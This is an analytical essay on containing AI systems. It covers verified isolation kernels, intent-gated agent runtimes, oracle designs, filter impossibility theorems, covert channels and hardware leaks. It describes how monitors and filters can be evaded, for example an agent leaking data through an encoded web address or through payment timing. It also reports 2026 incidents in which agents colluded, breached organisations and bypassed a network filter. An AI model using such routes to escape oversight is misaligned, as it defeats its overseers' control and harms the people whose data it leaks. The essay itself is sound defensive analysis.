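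*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes the theorems informally. Integrity means that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other machine unchanged. Confidentiality, a form of noninterference, means that an observer can't distinguish two system states that differ only in a customer's private data, except through information that the policy allows out. The team also proved that the code always finishes and never hits a runtime error.

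Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines and wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues raise the total to about 330,000 lines but describe the coverage more narrowly. The proofs cover the main operations for managing virtual machines and some of the error-handling code, but not yet the management of certain attached devices or the virtual interrupt controller. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, but when it released the engine, outsiders had only the company's own account of them.

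The company could use such a service by putting its assistant in one virtual machine and payroll in another. If the hardware and compiler work as AWS assumes, the assistant could not read or change payroll's memory through the verified operations, whatever programs it wrote. The guarantee does not cover connections the company sets up itself. If the assistant has the password to the payroll database, it can change salaries over the network without breaking the isolation between the machines.

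### Structural limits on AI agents

A monitor can enforce rules that no checker can decide, so some writers now propose building AI agents around a monitor. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026), who works for the company Mashin, argues that agents should have no direct way to act on the world. McCann distinguishes the effects a system can produce from the effects its rules cover, and wants a design in which the two are provably the same.

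His example is an agent that can query a database, send email and browse the web. A filter checks its emails for sensitive information. The agent gets sensitive data from the database, encodes it in a web address and visits that address, which sends the data out through a tool nobody was checking. The arrangement fails Anderson's first requirement, however good the filter is.

McCann's *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) describes the proposed remedy in detail. Programs in his language can perform any computation, but instead of producing effects they can only produce "intents", finite records that each name an action, its target and its parameters. A separate runtime checks each intent against the policy, records the decision and then carries out the action, refuses it or refers it to somebody else. The main theorem is that no effect occurs without prior approval. McCann proves it by going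 through the rules of the language and showing that only one of them produces effects and that this rule requires approval. The small machine similarly has only one instruction that changes memory.

This is a sound way to build an agent, and McCann is right that Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the runtime decides whether a record meets a condition without predicting what the program will do next. The idea is old, as he acknowledges. He presents his contribution as applying it to AI systems and proving the results, with 454 machine-checked theorems.

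Some of his arguments against the alternatives are weaker. He calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which a system can act, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent actions escapes it. That figure could be far too low for an agent looking for the uncovered route, since it wouldn't choose at random, and is too high for an agent that never uses that route. His criticism of monitors also applies only to those that can observe but not block, because he calls any monitor that can block a "governance boundary".

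He also claims that nobody can add such guarantees to an existing system, because most agent frameworks mix computation with actions. This seems too strong. The company could run an unmodified agent, written in ordinary Python, in a virtual machine whose only connection leads to a gate. The isolation would then force every request through the gate. *Intent-Driven Computing* comes close to allowing for this when it makes an exception for frameworks embedded in "a separate enforcement substrate".

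His theorems concern a small mathematical language, but the real system also relies on a runtime, a virtual machine and an operating system. McCann compared the implementation with the specification on more than 70,000 random inputs and found no disagreement. This is encouraging, but Pérez-Acle's random programs were also far easier to handle than hostile ones. Running the runtime on a verified kernel such as seL4 would reduce the code that people have to trust.

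The larger difficulty is the policy, because McCann says his design will enforce a bad policy as faithfully as a good one. In his example, the web request would now go through the runtime, but the runtime would still have to determine whether the address contained disguised sensitive data. It could use a judge, with the error rates that Ray measured, or apply a stricter rule, such as no browsing after a sensitive query.

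The consequences of an intent can also be hard to foresee even when the intent is easy to read. Many agents have a tool that runs any command on a computer. The runtime can check the command's short text against a list, but the command may start a program whose effects depend on an arbitrary computation. If the policy allows that, the company again has to predict what programs will do, unless the computer that runs the command has its own monitor.

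## Can a perfect barrier let useful output through?

The company can keep its assistant out of payroll, but the invoices, reports and answers it wants from the assistant have to cross the barrier. In a model with perfect walls, a machine that sends nothing out is safe but useless. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in 2010 that a system from which no information leaks "is impossible, or at least pointless". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes this remark to support the view that powerful AI can't be contained. But "pointless" is a different objection from "impossible", and it would apply even if the walls were perfect.

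Restricting what goes in also makes an AI system less useful. Fox cites another of Chalmers' points, that a system completely confined to a simulated world gets no information about the real one, so it can't help with any real problem.

### Ports and messages

Networks carry data in small blocks called packets, and each packet has a port number that shows which service it is for. The company can enforce the rule "no packet leaves through port 25" by comparing each packet's port number with 25, whatever the packet contains.

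The rule "no harmful message leaves" is much harder to enforce, because a filter can't read harm directly from the packet. If the message contains a program, the harm may depend on what the program does, and no algorithm can predict that for every program. If a person reads the message, the harm depends on what that person knows and does. The same invoice for 40 boxes is correct if the customer ordered 40 and false if they ordered 30. Undecidability explains the difficulty with programs, but the difficulty with people is that nobody has defined the forbidden messages precisely enough for a filter to look for them.

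### Systems that only answer questions

One response is to narrow what the system may send. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. A system with aims of its own could choose its answers for their effect on the reader.

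An oracle could still be very valuable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that he would turn to this design if he knew superintelligence was only a decade away.

A later proposal, the counterfactual oracle, is meant to remove the system's motive to manipulate its readers. The designers hide a random selection of answers from everyone and score the system only on those, so that it chooses each answer as if nobody would read it. The system then gains nothing by influencing readers, but only if a high score is its sole goal.

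### Ten yes-or-no answers

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a much narrower channel. People would ask the system only "safe questions", which a person could answer without its help, and the answer could be a single bit. A group of experts would review each question first.

His example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, exactly one of which works. Each takes three years to develop and test. If the scientist tosses a coin to decide which to try first, finding the working cure takes 4.5 years on average. With an honest and well-informed system it takes three years, and with a hostile one it takes six, which is also the worst case with a coin toss.

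Ten one-bit answers can form 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible sequences. Whatever the system computes, it can only output one of them, which limits how much information gets out. Someone who learned ten bits of a 256-bit encryption key would still have 2<sup>246</sup> keys to try. But ten bits are enough to give the director's salary to the nearest thousand dollars, if it is below about a million.

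This count is right only if nothing but the answers gets out. If the system may also decline to answer, each reply has three possible values, and ten replies allow 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 transcripts. An observer who can time the replies may learn more. The limit on answers also has to cover the whole time the system is in use, because 20 answers allow more than a million transcripts.

A single "yes" could start a war if somebody had decided to act on it, so limiting the number of bits a system can output doesn't limit how much harm it can cause. But it does make the possible consequences easier to check. If people decide in advance what they will do after each transcript, the system can choose among at most 1,024 courses of action. They could examine all of these and go ahead only if even the worst is acceptable.

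Reviewing each question separately doesn't guarantee that the combined answers are safe. Ten questions could each ask the system to choose between two harmless ingredients, and one of the 1,024 possible mixtures could still be poisonous. Good questions are also hard to find. If people could have worked out the answer themselves, the system only saves them time. A run of helpful answers would also tempt them to ask broader questions.

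In the 2016 version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues also say that even a minimal channel can't fully guarantee safety. Yampolskiy doesn't claim that it can. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes that his protocol will give researchers "a little more time".

### Releasing only what a checker can verify

A yes-or-no answer can be a lie. The company could prevent lies by releasing only results that come with a formal proof, much as a host running proof-carrying code accepts only programs that come with one. It would work like this:

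1. People write a statement in a formal language, such as "this tax program never outputs a negative amount".
2. The contained system looks for a proof.
3. A small checker outside the system tests each step of the proof.
4. At a fixed time, the checker prints "proved" if it has received a valid proof, and "not proved" otherwise.

If the checker is correct, every statement it marks "proved" is true, whatever the system's motives. The system can still withhold proofs, so ten statements again allow 1,024 transcripts. Some true statements have no proof, and the system will fail to find proofs of others, but undecidability does little harm here because people only miss those results.

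People might also want to read the proof, but most theorems have many proofs, and the system could convey information by choosing among them. Printing only the verdict avoids this. The same problem arises if the system writes the tax program as well as the proof, because many different programs never output a negative amount. Some of these programs also calculate the tax wrongly, even though they satisfy the statement.

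True results can be harmful too. A proof that a bank's encryption is weak would help thieves as well as the bank. So before people submit a statement, they have to consider what would happen if they learned it was true.

### Filters that judge meaning

Most developers let their models write free text and use a filter to catch harmful output. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue that such filters have limits that better machine learning won't remove. They model a filter as a function that returns a text unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set, P, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text such as "I am unable to answer". A filter is semantic if P depends on what texts mean, and syntactic if P depends on patterns in the texts, such as whether they contain words on a list.

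Glukhov and colleagues' undecidability argument concerns texts that contain programs. If P permits programs with some behaviours and forbids programs with others, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can always tell which programs are permitted. They acknowledge that real outputs have limited length and real computers have limited memory, so the theorem "does not technically apply". They cite malware detection as evidence that the task is still hard in practice.

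They therefore add a second theorem, for outputs of limited length. It relies on three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its output if a user asks it to.
- A forbidden text remains forbidden after a transformation that its reader can reverse.
- The filter doesn't know which transformations the reader can reverse.

Suppose P contains some texts but not all. For any permitted text, some reversible transformation turns a forbidden text into it. The reader may be able to reverse that transformation, so the filter must also forbid the permitted text, which is a contradiction. Therefore, P contains either every text or none.

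The proof is valid, and it shows that a filter can't always determine from a text alone what the text will mean to its reader. But the filter's rule is extremely strict, because it bans any text that *might* carry a forbidden meaning for somebody. The result also doesn't imply that every secret will leak. If the assistant has never had access to any information about the director's salary, it can't disclose the salary in any code, so the company can protect that secret by controlling what the assistant reads. This doesn't help with dangerous knowledge that the system can work out for itself, such as how to write malware.

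Glukhov and colleagues list several things that the second theorem doesn't cover. A filter might consider the user's request together with the reply, or developers might inspect the model's internal workings. The models of 2023 also made mistakes when following complicated instructions, although tools for running code could reduce these. Syntactic filters have a problem too, they write, because messages that are each permitted can add up to something forbidden, like the ten harmless ingredients. They recommend treating the matter as a security problem and using access controls to limit which data and tools an untrusted request can reach.

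### Filters that run out of time

The filter in that theorem lacks information about the reader. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that have too little time. Their main results assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that are quick to set but take a long, predictable time to solve, however many computers work on them.

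In the best-known example, the solver starts with a number r, squares it, keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this t times. The result is

r<sup>2<sup>t</sup></sup> mod n

where n is the product of two primes, p and q, that only the setter knows. The solver apparently has to do all t squarings, one after another. The setter can divide 2<sup>t</sup> by (p − 1)(q − 1), take the remainder e, and compute r<sup>e</sup> mod n instead. For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Then (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, and 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. With very large primes and an enormous t, the setter still needs only a moment. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut, but cryptographers have relied on this kind of assumption since the 1990s.

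Ball and colleagues use such puzzles to prove two theorems about filters:

- **Filters on requests.** For any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there are a model and a source of hostile requests such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the hostile requests from the innocent ones.
- **Filters on outputs.** For every model M there are another model, M′, that runs about as fast, and a measure of harm, such that M′ produces outputs that are harmful by that measure but that no efficient filter can tell from M's. The filter may even run for longer than the model.

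They also prove versions in which the model cooperates with a hostile user. These versions hold against request filters that run longer than the model. Another theorem covers some filters that rewrite requests instead of rejecting them.

The proof of the output theorem constructs both M′ and the measure of harm. Whether an output counts as harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle that no efficient algorithm can solve. A human reader couldn't solve it either, so the measure doesn't model someone reading dangerous instructions. Ball and colleagues interpret it as whether an output proves harmful in the world once somebody acts on it. Their example of an output that is hard to judge is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Some plans may well have consequences that nobody can work out in advance, but the theorem doesn't establish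 which real plans do.

The paper also notes that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. The proof-only design meets this condition, because a small program can check whether a proof is valid.

Ball and colleagues go too far in concluding that filters outside the model can't achieve safety. Their theorems show that some models defeat all filters of a certain kind, whereas the company needs one filter that works for its own model and its own rule. They concede that their models behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves stole over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. I find this reply persuasive for a very capable system that is trying to get something past the filter, since such a system would look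 for edge cases.

Ball and colleagues also apply their results to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could check the outputs of other systems. They argue that even a checker stronger than the system it checks may miss dangerous outputs, and that if a trusted checker is as capable as the untrusted system, it's unclear why anyone would use the untrusted one. Proof checking partly addresses the second objection, because a checker can be far weaker than the system it checks if that system has to supply a proof.

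### Gödel's theorem and AI safeguards

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes a more sweeping claim. Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that for any policy on what users may ask an AI system, some forbidden prompts will get past the safeguards. The argument adapts a 1974 proof by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

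1. Infinitely many prompts are forbidden, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words.
2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs are at most n bits long, so for infinitely many forbidden prompts x, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" is true.
3. Write a program that searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until a checker accepts a proof of this statement for some x, and then outputs x.
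4. This program needs only about log<sub>2</sub> n bits to store n, plus a fixed number of bits for everything else. If n is large, the program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the program ever output a prompt x, then x would be the output of a program shorter than n bits, and the checker would have accepted a proof of something false. So a sound checker never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is true for infinitely many x.

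This shows that the checker can't prove certain facts about the lengths of programs. But a safeguard has to determine whether a prompt is forbidden, which is a different question. Suppose the policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "payroll". A filter can enforce this perfectly by searching for the word, without computing the length of the shortest program that outputs the prompt. So Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow.

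The proof assumes much of what it is meant to rule out. In step 3, the program goes through every forbidden prompt up to a given length. Anyone who could list those prompts could also build a filter by checking whether a new prompt is on the list.

Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false, and Vassilev treats the checker's failure to prove it as confirming the theorem. But the theorem is supposed to be about truths that a checker can't prove, and no sound checker should prove a falsehood.

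The paper's practical evidence is better. It cites a large public competition in which only a few per cent of individual attacks succeeded, but attackers who kept trying could get nearly every AI agent to break its rules. That is a good reason, independent of Gödel's theorem, to distrust current filters and to follow Vassilev's advice that developers keep looking for new attacks and updating their rules.

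### Rejecting whatever is doubtful

A filter may also refuse too much. Glukhov and colleagues require their filter to pass every permitted text. Ball and colleagues require filters on requests to accept innocent ones with high probability, to rule out a filter that rejects everything. Without such requirements, a sound filter is easy to build, because it can reject every output that nobody has shown to be harmless.

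A language model acting as a judge may give a wrong verdict with high confidence, so rejecting only the texts it marks as uncertain isn't sound. In Ray's tests, even a judge that blocked most harmless requests missed some violations.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which the system may send only texts that people have approved in advance. For example, the company could let its assistant send only invoices in a fixed form, each naming one of 200 customers, one of 50 products and a quantity from 1 to 99. This allows 990,000 possible invoices, so each one carries just under 20 bits. No single invoice can contain a persuasive letter or a program, but a thousand invoices could together carry nearly 20,000 bits, enough for about 2,500 characters of text. Any invoice could also bill a customer for something they never ordered.

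The company could add a check that each invoice matches an order. If the order determines the whole invoice, including when it goes out, the assistant has no choices left and can't use the invoices to send anything else. But then a simple program could write the invoices, and the company wouldn't need an AI system for them. An AI system is useful because it makes choices that people haven't already made, and it could misuse those same choices.

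### What each design gives up

| Design | What may leave | What people give up |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed machine | Nothing | Every benefit of the system |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | At most ten bits | Explanations, and ideas that nobody thought to ask about |
| Proof-only system | Verdicts on formal statements | Help with anything they can't state formally, such as how to word a letter |
| Approved texts | Items from a fixed list | Any reply that nobody foresaw |
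| Free text with a judge | Whatever the judge passes | The guarantee |

Babcock and colleagues classify containment measures by how much they burden developers or limit the system. A "light" measure is about as much work for developers as using a software library, a "medium" one noticeably reduces performance or makes development harder, and a "heavy" one severely limits the system's usefulness. Limiting a system to a few multiple-choice answers falls near the heavy end of their scale, and they call heavy measures with theoretical guarantees a "gold standard". In 2016 they thought light measures were enough for research at the time, but unlikely to be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. They also thought the strictest proposals were too burdensome for competing projects. A company whose rivals let their assistants write freely would have a strong commercial reason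 to choose the last row of the table.

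## What does a proof about a barrier leave out?

Suppose the company moves its assistant to a computer that runs seL4, a microkernel with proofs that no program can change another's memory without authority. Those proofs are about a mathematical model of the kernel and the processor. Payroll is on a physical computer, which also runs unverified software and which an employee has to set up. Even if the proofs are correct, they protect payroll only to the extent that this computer matches the model.

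### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists noticed one kind of mismatch before anybody had verified a kernel. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service, meaning a program that somebody else wrote. The customer wants the service's results but doesn't want it to pass the data to the service's owner. The company is in the same position if the assistant has to read the director's salary to do its work.

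Some leaks are obvious, such as writing a file that the owner can read. Others are less obvious. If the owner receives a copy of the bill, the service can encode data in the amount. It can also send data through files that it may only read. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another has it open, so the service can open a file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. The owner's program tries to open the same file for writing and gets an error only if the signal is 1. Lampson shows that three such files are enough for a steady stream of bits. One carries the data, and the other two signal when a bit is ready and when it has arrived.

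In Lampson's last example, the service varies the load it puts on the computer, and another program measures how fast the machine is running. This signal is noisy, but codes from information theory can get a message through reliably if the load has any effect on the speed at all.

Lampson called routes like this last one "covert channels". Later writers use the term for any route that carries information but wasn't designed to, including the file locks.

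Lampson proposed several rules for blocking such routes. The simplest is that a confined program must never call another program, but this is impractical because a program calls the operating system whenever it reads a file or needs more memory. The operating system therefore has to be trustworthy, and its designers have to find and block every channel. Lampson thought the number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite". He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to list them all in even a moderately complex system.

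A system that people have proved secure may still leak secrets, for reasons unrelated to Rice's theorem. A noninterference proof shows that secrets don't affect what an observer sees, but somebody first has to define what the observer sees. If the definition includes the content of each payment but not its time, the theorem can be true even though an observer can work out a secret salary from the payment times.

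For example, suppose the assistant can choose the minute of the hour when each payment goes out. There are 60 choices, so each payment can carry nearly six bits to anyone at the bank who knows the code. Two payments are enough to send the director's salary to the nearest thousand dollars, which takes ten bits.

Lampson's remedy for channels like this is "masking", in which the customer decides in advance everything that goes into the channel. The company could send all payments at noon, regardless of the time the assistant picks. If masking is too burdensome, he suggests limiting the channel's capacity instead. If the company allowed only two payment times and one payment a day, the same leak would take ten working days.

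### Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws the results away. But the early work may have loaded data into a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, and the processor doesn't empty the cache when it discards the results. Another program can time its own memory accesses to work out what the processor loaded.

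In January 2018, several research teams disclosed that attackers could use this behaviour to steal secrets. In the Spectre attacks, the processor's wrong guesses make a harmless program leave traces of its own data in the cache. In Meltdown, an ordinary program could obtain data from the kernel's memory, because many processors started using the data before enforcing the rule against reading it.

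Neither attack needs a bug in the software. Programmers and verifiers rely on a processor's instruction set, the published rules for what each instruction does to registers and memory. The affected processors followed those rules, because the results of the wrong guesses never reached a register that a program could read directly. The secrets leaked through timing, which the rules don't cover. A proof that used the instruction set as its model of the processor would have stayed valid but missed the leak.

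Hardware can also violate a proof's assumptions. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, by Yoongu Kim and colleagues (2014), showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could change bits in neighbouring rows. The proof about the monitor on the small machine assumes that only a write instruction changes a cell. On a chip with this fault, that assumption is false, so the payroll total could change even if the monitor blocked every forbidden write.

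### Time protection for seL4

The seL4 proofs rule out leaks through stored data, but they contain no concept of time, so they can't establish anything about timing channels (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019, *Can We Prove Time Protection?*). The team behind seL4 has been trying to extend the proofs to timing channels since 2018.

Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, argued that an operating system should isolate programs in time as well as in memory, and described a version of seL4 that did so. Two programs can signal to each other through a cache because they compete for space in it. If one program fills the cache, the other's data is no longer there, and its next access is slow. Time protection removes the competition in three ways:

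- The kernel divides the large caches between the programs, so that neither can displace the other's data.
- It resets the small caches and other short-term records inside the processor core whenever it switches from one program to another, because these are too small to divide.
- It then waits until the longest time that the reset could take has passed. Otherwise the length of the reset would itself reveal what the last program had been doing.

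Tests on Arm and x86 processors, the types in most phones and laptops, showed that this works as far as the hardware allows. But the processors had no instruction for resetting some of their internal records, so the kernel couldn't close every channel. According to the project's web page, Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, complete time protection isn't possible on current hardware.

Researchers at ETH Zurich have since built the missing instruction into an open-source processor. It increased the chip's area by 0.4%, and the reset takes no longer than emptying the core's data cache would anyway. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) extends the idea to a more complicated processor that reorders its instructions, where it reduces performance by 1.0%.

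Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, measured one channel on the simpler processor. One program sent a 0 by doing nothing or a 1 by making a particular request to the kernel. A second program timed its own requests. When both programs used the same copy of the kernel, the channel carried 9.6 thousandths of a bit per measurement, so sending one bit took at least a hundred measurements. As Lampson pointed out, a slow channel still works. When each program had its own copy of the kernel, Buckley and colleagues could no longer tell the signal from random noise.

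Proving that such defences work is harder than measuring their effect. The contents of a cache depend on the exact order in which the processor accesses memory, and manufacturers don't publish enough detail to predict that order. Buckley and colleagues therefore keep a set of all the addresses that the kernel might access on a program's behalf, and require the set to stay within that program's share of memory. They then prove that no sequence of accesses within the set can leak anything, so they don't need to predict the order.

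This proof requires the hardware to provide resets that work as described, and somebody has to prove that seL4 stays within those sets of addresses. The proof covers only a single processor core that runs one program at a time, with no permitted communication between the isolated programs. It does not cover channels through heat, power use, radio waves or sound.

Even before it was finished, the attempt exposed a weakness in Ge's version of seL4. That version read certain data into part of the cache in a fixed order, which was meant to put that part into a known state. Buckley and colleagues realised that this method can't be relied on unless the manufacturer reveals how the cache chooses what to discard.

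By September 2026 the second condition still wasn't met. At that month's seL4 conference, Sison (2026) reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that the original plan would have broken existing proofs in more than 685 places, on top of those the team had already repaired. The team now uses a fixed set of addresses and is still proving, for the kernel's mathematical specification, that the kernel's objects never refer to anything outside it. Work on carrying that proof over to the C code also continues. The waiting times also require a reliable upper limit on how long kernel operations can take, and Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026) say in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* that the analysis needed to establish that limit is unfinished too. The delay is partly because the project stopped when a grant ran out and restarted only in 2025.

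All of this applies only to programs that never communicate. The company would want the assistant to send invoices out while learning nothing in return. Sison explains that even a one-way channel through shared memory leaks information back to the sender, because the receiver's reading displaces data from the cache and the sender can notice the delay. Copying each message into separate memory closes the leak but adds roughly 19 to 34% overhead per page of memory. The team is building a faster version on hardware whose cache the kernel can divide and reset in parts, but has not yet verified it.

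### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Unverified software around verified code causes more ordinary trouble. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so the service survives if one crashes. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to program correctly, and all three prototypes came with machine-checked proofs.

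Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others. They also built a tool that caused realistic network and disk faults, such as delivering a message twice or interrupting a write halfway. They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols, and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
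|---|---|---|
| The layer that connects verified code to the network, disk and clients | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| The specification | 2 | A test checked a condition that was always true |
| The verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that any program had passed if the proof engine had crashed |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer could make a server crash or hang. That layer, the specifications and the auxiliary tools usually came to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted computing base.

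One of the 11 shows a gap between model and machine particularly clearly. A function that Verdi's developers had generated from verified code used more memory the further a server had fallen behind. Once a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server that was helping the lagging one catch up. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not include a memory limit.

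The other specification bug is less clear-cut. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off the code that stops it from carrying out a repeated request twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require that protection. The developers replied that they had known this and hadn't taken the specification to include it. Both sides may be right, but a programmer who assumed the proof covered repeated requests would have been wrong.

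seL4 has a similar gap. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, notes that nobody has proved that the kernel's mathematical specification matches the descriptions in the reference manual, which developers actually read. Sison's group is now writing such proofs, and they are almost complete for a few of the kernel's operations.

The study supports verification as much as it counts against it. Fonseca and colleagues also reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, and found that 12 of the 555 serious bugs were protocol bugs. They warn against comparing total bug counts between the two groups, since the unverified systems are larger and have many more features and users. But the verified systems had no protocol bugs, and this is probably not a coincidence. A verified component can fail to do what its proof guarantees only if the programmer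 makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides it.

For a barrier around an AI system, where the bugs are matters more than how many there are. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a set of tests for the places where verified code meets everything else, and the tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. An AI system trying to get out could search the same places for bugs.

### Settings and the incidents of 2026

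A perfect kernel on perfect hardware still enforces whatever rules people give it. The monitor on the small machine allows writes to cells 100 to 199, and payroll is in cell 250. If an employee types 299 as the upper limit by mistake, the same proof by induction still works with the new number. It correctly shows that nothing outside cells 100 to 299 ever changes, but that doesn't help the director, because the monitor now allows writes to payroll. People also have to write the policy that seL4 enforces and set up the state it starts from.

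Three incidents in 2026 give some evidence about which assumptions fail in practice:

- OpenAI treated the agents in a July security evaluation as isolated, but METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
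- Anthropic assumed that it had configured its own security evaluations correctly, but its Claude models breached three real organisations during them, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).
- OpenAI relied on a network filter to keep a training run away from outside services, but on 20 September an agent got past it and queried another company's chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

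As far as is publicly known, none of these barriers was formally verified. As of early October 2026, nobody had reported an AI system breaking out of a formally verified barrier. This is weak evidence in favour of such barriers, because very few AI systems run behind them.

A verified kernel wouldn't necessarily have prevented the incidents either, because its guarantee doesn't cover connections that people set up themselves. A proof about the whole arrangement might have helped more, because whoever wrote it would have had to list every connection they assumed didn't exist. Testing those assumptions directly, as Fonseca and colleagues did, takes much less work and could have exposed the same mistakes.

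### How much of the world has to be in the model?

Some researchers want proofs to cover far more than kernels. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people should build powerful AI only in forms that provably meet human requirements, and that nothing else can guarantee control. They expect AI to find the proofs, which a small program can then check, much as in proof-carrying code.

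They also hope to replace neural networks with programs that people can verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated tool that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program to do the same job. A verification tool then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. He also proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, using the rules for selling drugs as a model.

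In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) divide the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the payroll rule, the world model only has to describe a computer. If the rule is that nobody loses money because of a misleading invoice, the model has to include the accountant and every customer. Critics of these proposals doubt that anyone can build such a model. Biology and chemistry have nothing like a complete set of rules on which to base a proof. Even with complete rules, nobody can measure the starting conditions accurately enough to make the prediction.

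A world model can be safe without being accurate if it allows for every possible behaviour of whatever its builders don't understand. Buckley and colleagues don't know in what order a processor will access memory, so their proof allows for every order. This works for caches because the kernel can confine all the possible behaviours to one region, but it doesn't work for the accountant, who can approve any payment. If the model allows the accountant to do anything after reading a message, the only way to prove that no bad payment goes out is to stop the accountant from reading messages or approving payments.

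Another reply is that a guarantee can be a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this, but the probability is only as good as the model behind it. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a harmful payment is at most one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Then the most that anyone can claim is

0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001

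or slightly over 1%. A better proof would improve only the first number. Reducing the second takes experiments and experience, and an AI system that looks for the model's mistakes would make past experience less reliable.

Supporters of provable safety also answer that the slow progress of formal methods so far is a poor guide to the future, because AI systems are becoming much better at mathematics and the need for strong defences is growing. Better AI could plausibly make proofs much easier to write. But a system can be good at proofs without knowing how an accountant will react to an invoice.

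So the critics are probably right about harm in general, but their argument does little to weaken the case for narrower guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a similar position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers claim far too much for it.

Recent progress has also been narrow. The seL4 Foundation reports that the proof that seL4 isolates programs from one another now covers its code for 64-bit Arm processors, under a published list of assumptions. A German government agency is funding the work on time protection, and the Munich company PlanV will verify the design of the processor's reset instruction, which the kernel proofs currently assume is correct. That would replace one assumption about the hardware with a theorem about its design, but the manufacturer would still have to make chips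 that follow the design.

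## Can a guarantee survive when the system rewrites itself?

Suppose the company lets its assistant improve its own program. On Monday an engineer proves that the program never writes to payroll. That night the assistant replaces part of it, so the proof doesn't cover the program now running. The engineer could start a new proof, but the assistant may change the program again before she finishes.

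Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can solve this problem for a general AI system, in the same preprint that uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue against verification on finite machines.

### Predicting the next version

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a function, Φ, that takes a program's text and returns the text of its next version. Φ must be computable and always finish, but it can make any change. His Theorem 7 shows that for a wide class of these functions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it keeps its safety status, meaning that it and its next version are both safe or both unsafe.

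In his proof, Gumbau Mezquita assumes that Φ turns programs that behave alike into programs that behave alike, which makes "keeps its safety status" a semantic property. He also assumes that some programs keep their status and others lose it. Rice's theorem then implies that the property is undecidable.

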